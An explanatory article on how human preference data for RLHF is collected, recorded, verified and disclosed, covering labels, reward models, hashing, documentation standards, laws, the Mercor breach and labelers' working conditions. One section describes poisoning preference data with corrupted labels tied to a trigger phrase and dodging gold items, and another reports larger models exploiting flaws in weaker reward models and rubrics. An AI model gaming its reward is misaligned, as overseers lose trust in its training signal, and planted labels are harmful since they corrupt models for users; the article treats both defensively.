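# Provenance and qualification of human preference data used in alignment training

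## What preference data is and what qualifying it means

Preference data are records of which answer somebody preferred. A record, called a preference pair or comparison, usually holds a prompt, two answers to it and a label marking the better answer. After a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) has learned to continue text, AI developers train it further on large numbers of these pairs. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the method relies on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. There is also no formula for qualities such as tact or clarity, so developers collect people's judgments and train the model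 on those.

Preference judgments can be careless, partisan, faked or planted. Qualifying a set of preference data means gathering evidence on whether it is fit for a stated training use, then deciding based on that evidence. What counts as evidence depends on what a label does during training, so it helps to trace one label through the whole process.

### One pair, from labeler to model

Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives a very small example of a preference pair. The prompt asks for the capital of France. Answer A is "Paris." Answer B is "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." A labeler, a person paid to compare or rate model answers, prefers B.

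In real collections, several people judge each pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 pairs that the chip company NVIDIA built with labelers from two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Three to five labelers marked each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). If four labelers gave the Paris pair +2, +1, +1 and −2, NVIDIA's procedure would keep the three closest marks, average them to 1.33 and round to 1, meaning B is slightly better. It would discard the −2, from a labeler who perhaps just wanted a one-word answer.

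NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* discards more information when it prepares the pairs for training, because it uses only the sign of the preference score. A positive score makes the second answer "chosen" and the first "rejected", whether the labelers found the second slightly better or much better. For a tie, the code puts the first answer in both places, so the model learns nothing from that pair. Reading the sign the wrong way round reverses every label in the dataset, and the resulting file still looks normal.

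Most training on pairs rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If A scores 0.8 and B scores 2.0, the difference is −1.2, so A has a 23 per cent chance of winning and B has a 77 per cent chance. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change these probabilities because the difference stays the same.

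A reward model learns such scores from preference pairs. For each pair, training computes the probability that the model gives to the labeler's choice, takes the negative logarithm as a penalty, and adjusts the model to reduce it. With the scores above, the penalty for the Paris pair is 0.26 if the label is correct and 1.46 if it is reversed. The push on the score gap equals the probability that the model gave to the answer marked as losing, which is 0.23 for the correct label and 0.77 for the reversed one. Because the model already ranks this pair correctly, the reversed label pushes the gap in the wrong direction more than three times as hard as the correct label pushes it in the right one.

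Once trained on the labels, the reward model scores new answers that the language model writes to new prompts, so the labels influence training on text that no labeler has read. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use the separate scorer. It compares the language model being trained with a frozen copy made before this training began. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the copy, multiplied by a constant β. The scores go into the same formula. If β is 0.1 and the two answers' logarithms differ by 12, the scores differ by 1.2, which gives 77 per cent as before. The logarithms can differ by 12 even when both answers have become less likely, for example if they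 are −3 for the chosen answer and −15 for the rejected one. Lambert reports that both answers often become less likely in practice, and that nobody is sure what the model becomes more likely to write instead.

### Where the feedback comes from

Much of the labeling is paid work, and some of it is done by experts. More than 6,400 labelers from 77 countries and regions took part in HelpSteer3-Preference. The vendors required a relevant degree for the science pairs, software engineering work experience for the code pairs, and fluency for pairs in other languages. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt.

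Ordinary users also provide preference data without being paid. Visitors to Arena, a public website for comparing models, vote for the better of two answers or call a tie. Chatbot companies put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 names feedback through such buttons as a source of user data. Each click rates only one answer, so it isn't a comparison by itself.

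Lambert estimates that an AI judge, a language model that compares or rates answers in place of a person, costs less than a cent per judgment. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. The distinction matters for qualification because collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't reduce a bias the labels share.

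Developers can build some preference pairs without a judge. Lambert's *Preference Data*, the web version of a chapter of his book, describes developers who pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, or an answer from a model that received a certain instruction with an answer from a model that did not.

The newest form is the rubric, a list of written criteria, usually for a single prompt, that an AI judge applies one at a time. Lambert's book reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. One criterion is that the response includes exactly five artifacts, which is close to a fact about the text. Another is that the language stimulates curiosity, which is a preference written as a checklist item.

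### What preferences still decide in 2026

For mathematics and code, developers have largely stopped collecting human preferences. They instead use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program sets the reward by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. NVIDIA's open Nemotron models are an example of this shift. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), verifiable rewards make up the primary stage of reinforcement learning, and RLHF comes afterwards to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of the interaction.

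Preference data is still used to train models for conversation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a system that sends each sample to either a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. For the Super model, NVIDIA also trained several specialist teacher models and distilled them into one. The teacher for chat and alignment learned mainly by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data, and it handled 20 per cent of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30 per cent in the second. These figures cover only one company's model, but they suggest that RLHF is not being phased out.

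According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), larger language models increasingly exploit flaws in the reward model that trains them, especially when the reward model is smaller or weaker than they are. NVIDIA addresses this with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about both answers before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training such a model to predict scores and a ranking, with a reward for matching those on record. The preference labels now serve as the correct answers in this training, so a wrong label rewards the model for a wrong prediction.

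Rubrics are an alternative to human preference data, with mixed results so far. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a model on rubric criteria without any new human labels, and people preferred its creative writing to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time. But a rubric can only reward what its author thought to include. In one experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AI judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while AI judges without it preferred the version from before training.

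Human comparisons also seem to help in making the rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tests models that write rubrics for judging long research reports. Rubrics from a model trained on an AI judge's reward picked the report that people preferred about 61 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Training on human preferences instead raised this slightly, to about 65 per cent, and combining both rewards added less than a point.

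### Provenance, lineage and fitness for a use

Provenance is the recorded origin of a comparison: who or what wrote the prompt, the answers and the label, and under what conditions. For HelpSteer3-Preference the outline is public. The prompts came from two collections of real chatbot conversations, 17 language models wrote the answers, and the labelers could search the web but had to keep away from AI tools. The individual record holds less. NVIDIA's catalogue lists its fields as the domain, the language, the conversation, the two answers, the overall score and up to three individual scores with reasons. No field tells a user which of the 17 models wrote which answer. (Documentation standards exist for this kind of fact, and developers follow them unevenly.)

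Lineage is the record of every change between collection and training. In the Paris example, it would cover the dropped fourth mark, the rounding and the reduction to a sign. Datasets can also change after publication. *dedup filtered HS3*, a copy of the dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face, has three of the original's domains instead of four and an added column of rubrics. The original's published statistics therefore don't describe the data used by a developer who trains on the copy.

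When preference data is reused, its origin matters for more than one model. NVIDIA trained the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano on HelpSteer3 (from vendor labelers), a subset of Arena votes (from anonymous website visitors) and a blend of synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adopted the same mixture, so a flaw in any of the three sources can reach both models.

Qualification always refers to a stated use. For example, HelpSteer3-Preference instructed labelers to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and requests for unsafe content. Even if the labels are excellent, they provide almost no evidence of how a model should treat a person who asks for help with a weapon. A developer could reasonably qualify the dataset for general helpfulness but reject it for safety training.

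### Four ways a label can be bad

The file holds the same −2 for the Paris pair whether the labeler misread the scale, likes short answers, pasted the pair into a chatbot and copied its rating, or took money from somebody to steer the model.

Honest error is the mildest of these. Suppose 77 per cent of careful labelers would choose B, and one label in ten then flips at random. B's share falls to about 72 per cent, and the score gap that a reward model learns shrinks from 1.2 to 0.92, but the model still scores B higher. Developers can detect this kind of error by having other labelers judge the same pair, showing it to the same labeler again later, or mixing in gold items, which are comparisons with a known right label. Finding errors that many labelers share, such as trusting a confidently stated date without looking it up, requires an expert or a reference source.

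Labelers whose preferences really differ will keep disagreeing when asked again. A labeler who prefers short answers will choose "Paris." next week too, and others will still choose differently. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs on which even the three closest scores spanned more than two points, because they thought the task was too subjective or labelers had missed something important. The filter doesn't distinguish between these causes, so if the disagreement comes from subjectivity, it removes information about what people want.

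*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) explains why the choice of evidence depends on the labeler's role. If labelers extend the developer's own judgment to new cases, the developer's gold items are a fair test. If they supply evidence about a fact, agreement among them suggests that they are converging on it. But if they stand in for a wider public, or have some authority of their own to settle how the model behaves, there is no reason to expect high agreement, and a developer who demands it is selecting for conformity. Coyne proposes splitting a labeling task into parts and deciding the labeler's role in each. In the Paris pair, whether the date 987 is correct is a question of evidence, but whether anyone wanted the date is not.

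These tests can favor labelers who take undisclosed shortcuts. A labeler who hands the work to a chatbot may agree with colleagues who do the same, give stable answers and pass the gold items. The data then look better than honest work, even though labels that a buyer paid for as human carry a machine's bias. NVIDIA's rule against AI tools isn't evidence that anyone followed it. That evidence has to come from the work itself, such as timing, records of the labelling session and checks on who was at the keyboard.

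An attacker can poison preference data by deliberately corrupting selected labels. The corrupted labels may be concentrated on one topic or trigger phrase and barely change the dataset's average quality, so a random sample of a few hundred pairs may contain none of them. An attacker who knows which pairs are gold items, whose known answers are used to check labelers, will also answer those correctly. To assess whether data has been poisoned, it is useful to establish who could add or change records and whether the file is still the one the labelers produced, and to test the trained model for the effects of poisoning.

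### How little outsiders can check

Developers and their vendors hold most of this evidence, where it exists. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, there are "no open models with fully open human preference data" that is "released with the methods used to collect it". His claim covers only human data, so open models with published AI-labelled pairs, such as Tülu 3 from the research institute Ai2, don't contradict it. Nor do standalone datasets, and he names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent human ones released for models. Whether Nemotron 3 Nano is an exception depends on how strictly one reads "fully". In his lecture slides, he makes the weaker claim that "very few" open models meet the standard.

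Part of the reason is that vendors' default terms often forbid the buyer to release the data, according to Lambert. Even less is public about the data behind closed models. The sections on training data, crowd workers and usage policy all begin on page 10 of Anthropic's document about the capabilities and training of Claude Opus 5, according to its table of contents.

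## Recording where each comparison came from

By the time a developer trains on a preference pair, people at several companies have handled it, and each knows only part of its history. The developer knows which model wrote the answers, the vendor that recruits and manages the labelers knows whom it paid, and only the labeler knows whether they read both answers to the end. Someone has to record these facts during the work, because nobody can work out from the finished label which version of the model wrote the answers or whether the labeler's instructions were outdated.

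### From developer to labeler and back

Lambert describes a fairly small vendor contract, worth about $500,000, which buys 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons at one to ten dollars each. The developer and the vendor first agree on written instructions, which are often intricate and full of corner cases. The vendor then assigns labelers and delivers their work in weekly batches over about six weeks. The developer uses the first batches for calibration, checking the labels and telling the vendor what to change, and expects to throw away more of this data than of the later batches.

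Because labeling instructions change during a project, two labels can contradict each other even when both labelers followed their instructions. Suppose labelers are first asked to prefer answers with helpful context, then asked in a week-four revision to prefer direct answers. A careful labeler might choose the longer answer to a question in week one and the one-word answer to the same question in week five. Without the version number of the instructions, a reviewer would mistake this for carelessness or a real difference in taste.

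The record has to identify the prompt's author separately from the judge, because a labeler who judges answers to their own prompt may reward the one that agrees with them. Lambert relays a question from the researcher John Schulman about whether the same person should do both. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation of six model families and found that in most early projects the labelers who judged the answers had also written the prompts. OpenAI instead drew on prompts that people had typed into its Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Using real conversations also raises questions of consent. A proposed class action, covered in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, alleges that outside companies review ChatGPT conversations without the users' permission.

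Developers want "on-policy" comparisons, in which the answers come from the model in training or a close relative. According to Lambert, these work better than comparisons of answers pooled from many popular models. Because the model keeps changing while the labelers work, the record needs a precise source for each answer. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, for example, so "our chat model" could refer to many different systems. It is more useful to record the checkpoint, a saved version of the model at one point in its training.

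A vendor's own account isn't enough to establish any of this. Lambert reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, and that others advertised customers they had never worked for. Vendors may also subcontract the work, and then the invoice doesn't name the company that managed the labelers.

### One record, filled in

The table shows what a developer could record for the Paris pair. The four marks come from the earlier example, on a scale where positive numbers favor answer B. The other details are invented.

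| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Comparison | No. 000417, batch 3 of 6 |
| Prompt | "What is the capital of France?" Written for this project by labeler P-2206, who did not judge the pair |
| Answer A | "Paris." From checkpoint 0812, temperature 0.7, no system prompt |
| Answer B | "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." From checkpoint 0826, same settings |
| Vendor | Vendor V, no subcontractor declared |
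| Instructions | Version 2.3, in force since September 7, 2026 |
| Kind of judge | Paid human labelers; AI tools forbidden |
| Label 1 | L-0031: +2. September 15, 14:02 UTC, 41 seconds, A shown first |
| Label 2 | L-0178: +1. September 15, 16:20 UTC, 65 seconds, B shown first |
| Label 3 | L-0442: +1. September 16, 09:11 UTC, 38 seconds, A shown first |
| Label 4 | L-0907: −2. September 16, 11:47 UTC, 12 seconds, B shown first |
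| Change 1 | September 21: script 1.4 kept the three closest marks and dropped −2 |
| Change 2 | September 21: same script averaged them to 1.33 and rounded to 1 |
| Change 3 | September 28: script 2.0 reduced the score to "B chosen, A rejected" |
| Change 4 | October 2: weight set to 0.5, because the dataset held too many geography questions |
| Integrity | Hash of the record at delivery, signed by Vendor V |

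The entries through the fourth label are the raw record, and nobody should edit them after delivery. Later steps only add lines, so a new user can try a different rule on the original labels. For example, averaging all four labels gives 0.5 instead of 1.33. That still favors B, but a developer who accepts only clear preferences might drop the pair.

Reweighting is easy to lose track of. A weight of 0.5 halves a pair's influence on the reward model. Instead of giving every geography question that weight, the developer could delete half of them at random and get roughly the same overall effect. The resulting file would look like a smaller dataset, and only its lineage would show that someone had chosen to reduce the influence of geography questions.

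Labeler IDs have to stay the same from batch to batch so that if labeler L-0907 turns out to have been cheating, the developer can find and remove everything that person labeled. Having the vendor reassign IDs every week protects labelers slightly better but makes this impossible.

### What hashing and signing prove

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common algorithm, produces 64 hexadecimal digits for a file of any size. Changing the −2 in the record to +2 would produce digits that look nothing like the old ones, and nobody has published a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. A developer who hashes each batch on arrival can therefore check later that the file hasn't changed since then. The hash has to be stored separately so that someone who can alter the file can't also replace the hash.

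One hash for a whole dataset shows that something has changed, but not where. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing every record, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash is left. For a dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference (40,476 pairs), a vendor needs 16 further hashes to prove that a record belongs to the set, and doesn't have to reveal the other records. The parties also have to agree on a standard file layout in advance, because saving the same data with its columns in another order produces a different hash.

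The vendor digitally signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file, though that person could have stolen the key. A timestamp from an outside service proves that the file existed by that time, but not that the labeling was done when the record claims.

A record can be false from the start and still have a valid hash and signature. This would happen if labeler L-0907 pasted the pair into a chatbot and copied its verdict, or if the record listed a wrong checkpoint number or an invented labeler.

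To check a record, a reviewer needs a second record kept by someone else. A developer whose own servers produced the answers can look up the checkpoint and time in its logs. Mercor (2026), a vendor that recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data, reports that many of its customers use their own platforms instead of Mercor's. The developer can then log the sessions while the vendor holds the identity documents, so a forger would have to match logs kept by another company. If the vendor runs everything, the developer has much less to check the vendor's records against.

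Lineage is easier to verify, at least for changes that an ordinary script makes. If the record includes the hash of the input, the exact script and the hash of the output, anyone with the raw data can rerun the script and compare the hashes. A filter that relies on a language model may not give the same result twice, so the developer should also save each of the filter's decisions.

Hashing labelers' email addresses to create pseudonymous IDs is a poor way to hide their names. Mercor has nearly five million registered experts, and an ordinary laptop can hash that many addresses in seconds, so anyone with the address list could match every ID to a person. Random IDs are safer, with the list that links them to names kept elsewhere.

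### Documentation standards

Researchers and standards bodies have published many templates for describing datasets. The table compares what eight of them cover about labelers and labels.

| Standard | On labelers | On labels |
|---|---|---|
| *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2018) | Who took part in the collection and what they earned | How the creators labeled and cleaned the data, and whether they kept the raw version |
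| *Data Statements* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) | Age, gender, ethnicity, native language, social position and training | No separate entry on label quality |
| *Data Cards* (Pushkarna and colleagues, 2022) | Kind of workforce, tasks, languages and locations | Meaning and distribution of the labels, number per example, quality measures |
| *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz and colleagues, 2022) | How the creators chose labelers, whose perspectives they sought, platform and pay | Treatment of disagreement, and how individual answers became the final label |
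| Croissant with its Responsible AI extension (MLCommons, 2024) | Demographics and labeling platform | Procedure, labels per item, analysis of agreement, automated labeling tools |
| Data Provenance Standards (Data & Trust Alliance, 2024) | No dedicated field | Source, dates, method of generation, licence and consent documents for the dataset |
| ISO/IEC 5259 (2024–2025) | How an organization should run labeling work | Quality measures and a process for labeling training data |
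| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Controls on suppliers in general | A documented process for recording the provenance of data |

*CrowdWorkSheets* fits preference data best because it treats disagreement as something to explain, not remove. A dataset that follows it should let a reader find out what happened to the dropped −2. Croissant has a practical advantage over the questionnaires because software can read it, and its file descriptions include a field for a hash.

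The two ISO standards cover how an organization works. An auditor can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, and the certificate is evidence that the company has a process for recording provenance, but it is weak evidence about any single dataset. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, designed its standards for trading data of every kind, which probably explains why they include so little about labelers.

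None of the eight requires a record of which model version produced each answer, and most describe a dataset as a whole. A developer could complete all of them honestly and still be unable to find the comparisons that labelers made under version 2.2 of the instructions.

### What developers disclose about human feedback

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drew up a disclosure list for companies that use RLHF in high-stakes or safety-critical applications. Five items concern the feedback itself:

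- the pretraining process and its data, which can introduce biases before any labeler is involved
- how the company selected and trained its labelers
- how it chose the examples to label and, if they came from a public application, what it did to prevent poisoning
- the type of feedback, such as comparisons or scores
- its quality checks, including how consistent labelers were with one another

Under the reward model, Casper and colleagues also list how the company treated disagreement, for instance as noise. They suggest disclosing the details privately to auditors where publishing them would help others build dangerous models. Their list is a reasonable minimum, but it has no item for later filtering or reweighting, and a company could satisfy it without keeping records of individual comparisons.

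Audits of documentation have found large gaps even in basic facts. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre, traced the licences and origins of more than 1,800 text datasets in a study published in 2023. On popular dataset-sharing sites, the licence was missing for more than 70 per cent of datasets, and the listed licences were wrong more than half the time. The audit didn't check whether labels were accurate or who made them. But a licence is one of the easiest things to record, and if uploaders so often omit it or get it wrong, a user has little reason to trust the rest of the page without verifying it.

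Chalkidis looked at preference data more directly, checking the documentation of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen against ten questions. Some early papers did well on several of Casper and colleagues' items. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, included the full labeling guidelines, and Anthropic released preference data from its early work. One project reported hiring 30 to 40 people through services such as Upwork and screening them partly by whether they agreed with the developers' own ratings.

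Later documents contain far less. For Gemma, Chalkidis found nothing on how Google chose labelers or prompts, how much preference data it collected or whether it filtered any. The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 don't explain whether or how the companies used human-collected data. On his five-point scale for the quality of information, only early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama scored highly. This is one reader's grading of public documents, and the companies may keep excellent private records. His six model families also leave out some of the more open developers. For instance, NVIDIA's description of HelpSteer3-Preference covers the labelers' qualifications, the treatment of disagreement and the filters in a way that was normal in 2022.

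The results of a broader index are similar. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including 12 on how they acquire data. These 12 include the five largest sources of new human-made data, the instructions given to the people who made it, their pay and location, and the sources and purpose of synthetic data. The average score on the 12 was 31 per cent. IBM met all 12, Google and Meta four each, Anthropic three and OpenAI one.

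The 12 indicators also cover web crawling and licensed text, so the scores don't measure preference data alone. The index's overall average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but part of that drop may come from stricter indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before. The stricter indicators can't easily explain that fall in participation.

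### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty with fines on August 2, 2026.

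The template covers every stage of training, including alignment, so preference data falls within it. But it sorts data by source and has no heading for paid labels. A dataset bought from a vendor fits best under private data from third parties, where a general description can be enough. User feedback belongs under user data, as in Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5. The section on synthetic data clearly covers answers that an AI model wrote for training, and arguably also covers an AI judge's verdicts on existing answers.

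Preference data is hard to see in these summaries because of their scale. If a developer buys 100,000 comparisons of about 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), it has about 100 million tokens of preference data. Johnston mentions in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Meta pretrained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. The comparisons would be less than 0.001% of the total, although they may greatly affect how the model treats people.

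The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is broader. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its documentation form includes the methods and resources a company used to annotate data and the models it used to generate synthetic data. That covers preference labels from paid labelers and probably those from AI judges. Regulators can request this information, but signatories don't have to publish it.

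California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, and it counts fine-tuning as training. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points in general ranges, the types of labels, any cleaning or modification, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The law clearly covers paid preference labels and user feedback. Whether it covers AI-made labels is again doubtful, because it defines synthetic data generation as making artificial data that resembles some original "seed" data, and a verdict on two answers hardly fits that description. The law does not require developers to disclose who the labelers were or how often they agreed.

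Anthropic's disclosure under AB 2013 shows that even when a disclosure duty applies, it can yield little information. According to Johnston, the document lists human preference data as one of four types of data and includes data labeling services and opted-in user contributions among the sources, but doesn't identify the services or give the number of comparisons. It puts the size of all Anthropic's training data together at "billions of tokens", which Johnston considers too low by a factor of at least 10,000. Johnston, a critic of the company, argues that the disclosure falls short of the statute, which is a question for courts to settle. But Johnston also thinks it may be the best among its peers, and finds OpenAI's and xAI's disclosures similarly vague.

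The future of AB 2013 is uncertain. Johnston reports that xAI is suing to block enforcement, arguing that the law compels speech and so violates the First Amendment. A December 2025 executive order also directed the federal government to challenge state AI laws, though an order can't repeal a state statute by itself.

### The breach at Mercor

Competing developers often buy from the same vendor, so a failure at that vendor can affect all of them. One such vendor, Mercor, had a breach in March 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed the breach and lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers.

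According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), before the attackers reached Mercor, they compromised a security scanner called Trivy. This gave them the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. They then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were online for only about 40 minutes but collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed them. Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. None of the provenance fields in the table above would have shown that a labeling platform depended on this library.

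How much the attackers learned about the developers remains disputed. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web, citing Wired, wrote that the breach may have exposed labeling protocols and AI companies' criteria for selecting data. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but carried on. In June, after an investigation with outside forensic experts, Mercor said that the impact on customer information was "very limited" because so many customers use their own platforms. It added that all frontier labs had since increased their work with it. But Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, wrote in July that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach. Mercor had an obvious interest in playing down the breach, and Lapsus$ had an interest in exaggerating what it held.

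Leaked labeling instructions would matter even if no labels leaked, because a person who knows a developer's labeling rules and rejection criteria can write dishonest labels that look compliant. If one vendor holds several developers' rules, a single theft helps an attacker target all of them. Stolen keys are a more direct danger, because an attacker who can log in as the vendor may be able to change labels as well as read them. If the attacker also has the signing key, they can sign the altered batch.

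None of these accounts describes altered labels, and Mercor's statement covers only exposed information. A customer that hashed its batches on arrival could rule out later changes to its own copies. To check labels that were still on a vendor's platform during a breach, the customer would need its own session logs or a fresh sample from other labelers.

The breach also showed that storing evidence about labelers is dangerous. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counts at least seven class actions and lists biometric data and computer screenshots among the exposed material. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients, and trained clients' models on material that may have belonged to other companies.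 Mercor strongly disputes the lawsuits' claims. Screenshots are among the better ways to confirm that a person did the work. If a vendor deletes them once the customer accepts a batch, the next breach will expose less, but nobody can check them if an auditor later doubts the labels.

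## Checking who the labelers are and whether they do the work themselves

The record of the Paris pair identifies its four labelers by number. A developer can't tell from the numbers alone whether L-0031 and L-0178 are two people or one person with two accounts, whether they read both answers, or whether a chatbot chose for them. The vendor can find out more, for example by monitoring the labelers' computers.

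### How people get this work and lose it

Many labelers turn to this work because they can't find enough other work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who work extra hours, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Mercor hired a writer, called Katya in the article. An AI interviewer named Melvin asked her specific questions about her résumé. She then had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. On her first project, several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers and long lists of criteria, and managers referred to the customer only as "the client". The project stopped after she had worked for two days, and a few days later a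 supervisor announced that it was cancelled.

Mercor next offered Katya work rating chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. The offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after she was to sign. She accepted because the first job had disappeared so suddenly, and she worked until she had to sleep. This is one person's account, but it suggests that labeling records could usefully include how much training the labeler had received and how many hours they had already worked that day.

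Pay varies widely. The advertisement that first led Katya to Mercor promised at least $45 an hour. According to Bloomberg reporting cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, some reviewers of Google's earlier chatbot Bard earned as little as $14 an hour. Some vendors pay by the task. In Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, the Indian journalist Bisma Farooq describes competing for assignments at the vendor Invisible Technologies, where she earned more if she finished more of them. A labeler paid this way loses money by taking the time to check a fact, such as whether Paris has been the capital since 987.

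Google uses contractors to hire many of the raters who assess the output of its AI products. The Nation (2025) reported an estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. That April, employees of one contractor, GlobalLogic, released a letter demanding pay parity and job security. SOMO, which researches multinational companies, cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic had dismissed workers who were improving Google's Gemini models and AI search features.

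Dismissing labelers can change a dataset even if every label is honest. If a vendor replaces half its labelers and the new ones prefer shorter answers, the reward model learns from a mix of preferences that nobody chose. A developer with stable labeler IDs and start dates can at least compare the labels from before and after the replacement.

### Hardship and label quality

AWU-CWA, a union within the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 in depth for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid for time without tasks. About 86 per cent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

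Two of the survey's results bear more directly on the labels. Some employers set an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers with such a target felt it was often too short for accurate work. Also, 87 per cent said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports 134 responses from Kenya to a ten-question online form, collected in December 2025. The researchers recruited respondents through a messaging channel run by a local data workers' collective, so the sample probably overrepresents people already in touch with organizers. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, against a national average of $540, and about half the respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone in the middle of both ranges would earn about $1.15 an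 hour. Sixty respondents saw graphic content every day, and those with more exposure didn't consistently earn more. Although 120 respondents labeled data, only 33 reported "verification of user preferences", the category closest to comparing answers.

These surveys are decent evidence of hardship among the people who answered. The evidence that hardship lowers label quality is much weaker, because neither survey measured label quality. AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that workers' lack of control leads to riskier AI systems, but they rely on workers' own reports.

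Some of the working conditions could change labels. A labeler with too little time can't check facts, and one without training has to guess what the instructions mean. The effect of money worries is harder to predict, because a labeler who fears losing the job may rush or may take extra care. That fear could also make labelers choose what they expect a reviewer to choose, which would raise agreement and hide differences in taste.

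A vendor could test much of this fairly cheaply. It could randomly give some labelers 90 seconds per pair and others three minutes, or vary their pay, and compare their accuracy on gold items, whose right answers it knows.

### Screening tests and gold items

A screening test shows that an applicant, or someone taking the test for them, could do the work on the day of the test. A good reputation on a labor platform may show even less. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a survey about drones, run in the summer of 2025, that admitted only people with an approval rate above 98 per cent. Among the 49 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 83.7 per cent still showed signs of AI use or admitted to it. Closely related internet addresses, found for 40.8 per cent, may mean that those participants were not working independently. If one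 person controlled three of the four accounts that judged the Paris pair, agreement among those three would not show that different people had reached the same judgment.

Gold items let a vendor keep checking after the screening test. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use a simple model to work out what the items reveal about effort. One version assumes that a labeler judges a share η of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. If a share p of careful people would pick a certain answer, this labeler picks it with probability

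ηp + (1 − η)/2

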